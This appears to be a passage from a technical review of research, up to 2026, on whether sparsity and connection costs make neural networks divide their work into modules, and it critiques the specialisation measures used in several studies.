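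With three hidden layers and a different nonlinear function for each input, L1 made the networks so sparse that the measure of grouping became unstable. The mixed penalty still produced modules, though some units became permanently inactive. Dropout also produced modular wiring. Like the noise that inspired the penalty, it disturbs active units more than less active ones, which might also explain why it worked so well in the image classifiers. All these tasks split perfectly into four parts, so they are close to the easiest possible test. In experiments with a related penalty, the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of parts in the task.

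The 2022 post also raised the questions of whether an earlier result with a position-based cost would replicate and what happens in bigger networks. None of the distance-cost studies described here reran an earlier experiment. Soligo and colleagues came closest when they adapted Brain-Inspired Modular Training to new tasks and again found modules. The networks in all these studies were small, with at most a few hundred units in a layer, so the results are little evidence of how a distance cost would affect a large network.

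## Whether sparse networks divide up their work: tests of function to 2026

A connection cost could split a network's wiring into distinct groups without dividing the work between them. To test how closely wiring and function are linked, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built the groups in by hand and measured what each one did. Their network has two subnetworks of 100 units each. Every unit connects to all the others in its own subnetwork, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the subnetworks exists. Each subnetwork receives one handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network has to output one of them; otherwise, it has to output the other.

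The task is close to ideal for specialisation because each subnetwork can read its own digit and needs only one bit from the other subnetwork, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

### How separate the wiring has to be

In this network Q depends only on p. With n units in each subnetwork, there are 2n² connections inside the subnetworks and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Chance would put half of them inside, which gives

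Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

With two equal groups, Q can never exceed 0.5.

| Fraction p of cross-connections | Cross-connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. First, they passed each subnetwork's output through a bottleneck of five units and retrained only the last set of weights to identify one digit or the other. The bottleneck was necessary because a retrained output layer could otherwise identify the digits even from a subnetwork with random weights. Second, they searched for the 5% of weights that could best identify a given digit with the rest switched off, and counted how many were in each subnetwork. Third, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how much each subnetwork's activity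 changed.

The first and third measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49. The second began to rise earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.40. At a Q of 0.35, a network's wiring was clearly grouped, but the network could have almost no specialisation. Even at a Q of 0.49, there were 100 connections in each direction to carry one bit.

These thresholds don't apply to other networks, because the highest possible Q depends on the number of groups. For example, we can't use them to judge whether the evolved networks with a median Q of 0.42 were specialised. But they show that a moderate rise in Q is poor evidence of a division of labour.

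In a 2025 journal article, Béna and Goodman found the same pattern with subnetworks of 25 units and a partly different set of measures. They also looked for conditions that favour specialisation, one of which is separable inputs. The subnetworks specialised less when the two digits were often the same, so that knowing one helped to predict the other, and more when each subnetwork received letters from its own separate set.

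Scarce resources also helped the subnetworks specialise. When each subnetwork received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of cross-connections. When both received both digits, the size of the subnetworks mattered more, and they specialised once each was too small to identify both digits alone. This is encouraging for connection costs, which make connections scarce. However, the experimenters had already divided the network into groups, and a connection cost would have to create that division.

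The measures can also miss a real division of labour. When each subnetwork had its own output, one often produced all the decisions while the other supplied context. The subnetwork producing the decisions needed information about both digits, so it counted as unspecialised. Specialisation also changed over time, and in networks with many cross-connections it dropped as soon as the subnetworks began to exchange information.

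Separate functions may come before separate wiring. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) penalised the information shared between two groups of units but did not penalise connections. The groups' activity separated first, and their wiring became moderately modular later.

### Grouping units by what they do

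Another approach is to group units that behave alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of L1, L2 and dropout. For each layer, they calculated how similar every pair of units was, then computed Q from these similarities instead of the weights. They expected L1 to raise Q by thinning the connections between subnetworks, L2 to have little effect and dropout to lower it.

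Dropout raised the score most. L1 had a surprisingly weak effect, similar to L2's, possibly because the two penalties left the weights about equally sparse. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout had made units into near-copies of one another, so that the network could still work when one was off. Such copies form tight clusters, but these clusters reflect redundancy and have little to do with dividing a task into parts. This redundancy may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers look more grouped.

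The answer also depended on what "behaving alike" means. Lange and colleagues compared units by how they responded to inputs and by how they affected the output, and got different groups from each comparison. Digit recognition has no obvious subtasks, so there may have been no correct grouping to find. Still, the disagreement suggests that researchers who claim to find functional modules should specify which kind of function they mean.

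### Small circuits in weight-sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and their OpenAI colleagues tested a limit on connections in much larger networks. They trained transformers, the design behind most language models, to predict Python code. A transformer has layers of ordinary units, which process each position in the text separately, and attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones.

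The training imposes an L0 constraint directly by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. The fraction of nonzero weights falls over roughly the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, and it becomes nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing every other part of the model at its average activity. At equal overall loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

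Part of this difference probably comes from how connections are counted. If ten units feed ten others, a dense model has 100 connections between them and a sparse one may have only a few, even if the task depends on the same few in both. The ratio therefore does not measure how much better the sparse model separates its tasks.

The circuits were also both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. They still worked when every other unit was frozen at its average value, and deleting them from the intact model badly damaged performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. Freezing units at their average is a fairly lenient test, though. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much harder to keep a circuit working when the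 other units took varied values from ordinary text.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. This partly answers the 2022 question about bigger networks, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

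### Why a small circuit need not be a module

One of the circuits, which has only 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a Python string. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where this signal determines the closing mark.

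The circuit's four main components, two units and two channels in the attention head, have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses only 9 of these, and the other 78% lead to parts of the network it doesn't need. A group with that many outside connections would make a poor module. The circuit for counting nested brackets is even more entangled with the rest of the network. Its simplified form uses 4 connections, but its six channels have 283.

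A circuit contains what one task needs, whereas a module must also be largely separate from the rest of the network. If the same ten units handled all 20 tasks, every circuit would be small, but there would be no division of labour. The sparse models are less extreme than this, but Gao and colleagues found that some units serve several tasks, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. They judged that there was much less sharing than in dense models.

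Circuit size does not measure how much the 20 circuits overlap. A more direct test of modularity would be to count the units the circuits share, or to delete one circuit and check whether the model can still do the other 19 tasks.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested more directly whether a sparsity penalty makes a network divide up its work. Their main network receives two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time. It has three layers of 300 units between input and output, and a separate block of seven outputs for each of the five computations. They trained 30 networks in each condition.

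To find out what each weight does, they set it to zero and measured how much the answers to each rule changed. If pᵣ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule r, its selectivity is

z = (Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's z is 0 if it affects all five rules equally, 0.375 if it affects two rules equally, and 1 if it affects only one. A layer's score, M, is the average of z over its weights, with weights that have larger effects counting more. A weight's effect on a rule counts only if the weight is among the most important quarter in its layer for that rule.

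The median M in the deepest of the three layers was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. These figures use a quick estimate of the effect of removing weights, but actually removing them gave the same pattern. The middle layer reached intermediate values, and the first layer stayed mostly shared. L2 gave lower selectivity than L1 in the deeper layers.

The shared first layer makes sense, since the rules all start from the same two numbers and can reuse intermediate results. Shi and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model, L1 can pick out exactly the features a task needs if these are not too strongly correlated with the features it doesn't need. They suggest that later layers may separate the features better, which would make selection easier there. They present this as a possible interpretation, because the proof does not cover the training of a real network.

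### What the selectivity score leaves open

M measures how selective the weights are, not whether they form groups, and Shi and colleagues do not compare it with a shuffle baseline. A baseline matters because removing connections can by itself raise M. A weight into the deepest layer can affect the answers only through the unit it feeds. If that unit connects equally to all 35 outputs, the weight's selectivity is 0. If only one of the unit's outgoing connections remains, the selectivity is 1, whichever output it leads to. If two equal connections remain, to outputs picked at random, the selectivity averages about 0.49.

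Some of the rise from 0.28 to 0.88 could therefore come from having fewer connections to the outputs. A similar problem arose with the L1 networks of Filan and colleagues, which looked more grouped than untrained networks but not more grouped than shuffled copies of themselves. Shuffling the output weights and recalculating M would provide a similar baseline.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the weights important to one rule could work alone. They kept those weights and set all the others to zero, including weights into the outputs. With a strong L1 penalty, the remaining part was nearly as accurate on its rule as the full network, and much smaller than the part that remained without the penalty. The smallest part, for a(a + b), contained about 1.1% of the network's weights. They used the same method to find working parts in networks trained on logic rules or pairs of digit images,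 and in a small transformer.

Accuracy on the other rules fell, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence of specialisation, but this would happen in almost any network with separate outputs. Weights into one rule's outputs don't affect the answers for the other four rules, so the procedure deletes every weight into the outputs of the rules it is not keeping. Those outputs then give the same answer whatever the input. They can still score fairly well because accuracy is measured on individual bits, and some bits rarely or never change. The second-lowest bit of a square, for instance, is always zero.

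The test therefore shows that L1 produces small parts that are sufficient for their rules, much like the circuits in the sparse transformers. It does not show that the parts are separate, which would require removing the weights important to one rule and checking whether the other four still worked.

The extracted parts could also be recombined without retraining. In one arrangement, the addition part computed a + b, and the multiplication part then multiplied the result by a. In another, separate parts computed a² and ab, and the addition part added them. With a strong L1 penalty, both arrangements were at least as accurate on a(a + b) as the full network. This is a good check that each part performs its operation, but it is weak evidence of modularity, because running the whole network twice, with its answer to a + b as an input the second time, would presumably work too. Recombination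 also succeeded without any penalty, though with larger parts.

The experimenters chose the rules and gave each one its own outputs, so the network did not have to learn how to separate the tasks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether similar parts would appear when the tasks are implicit, as in ordinary text.
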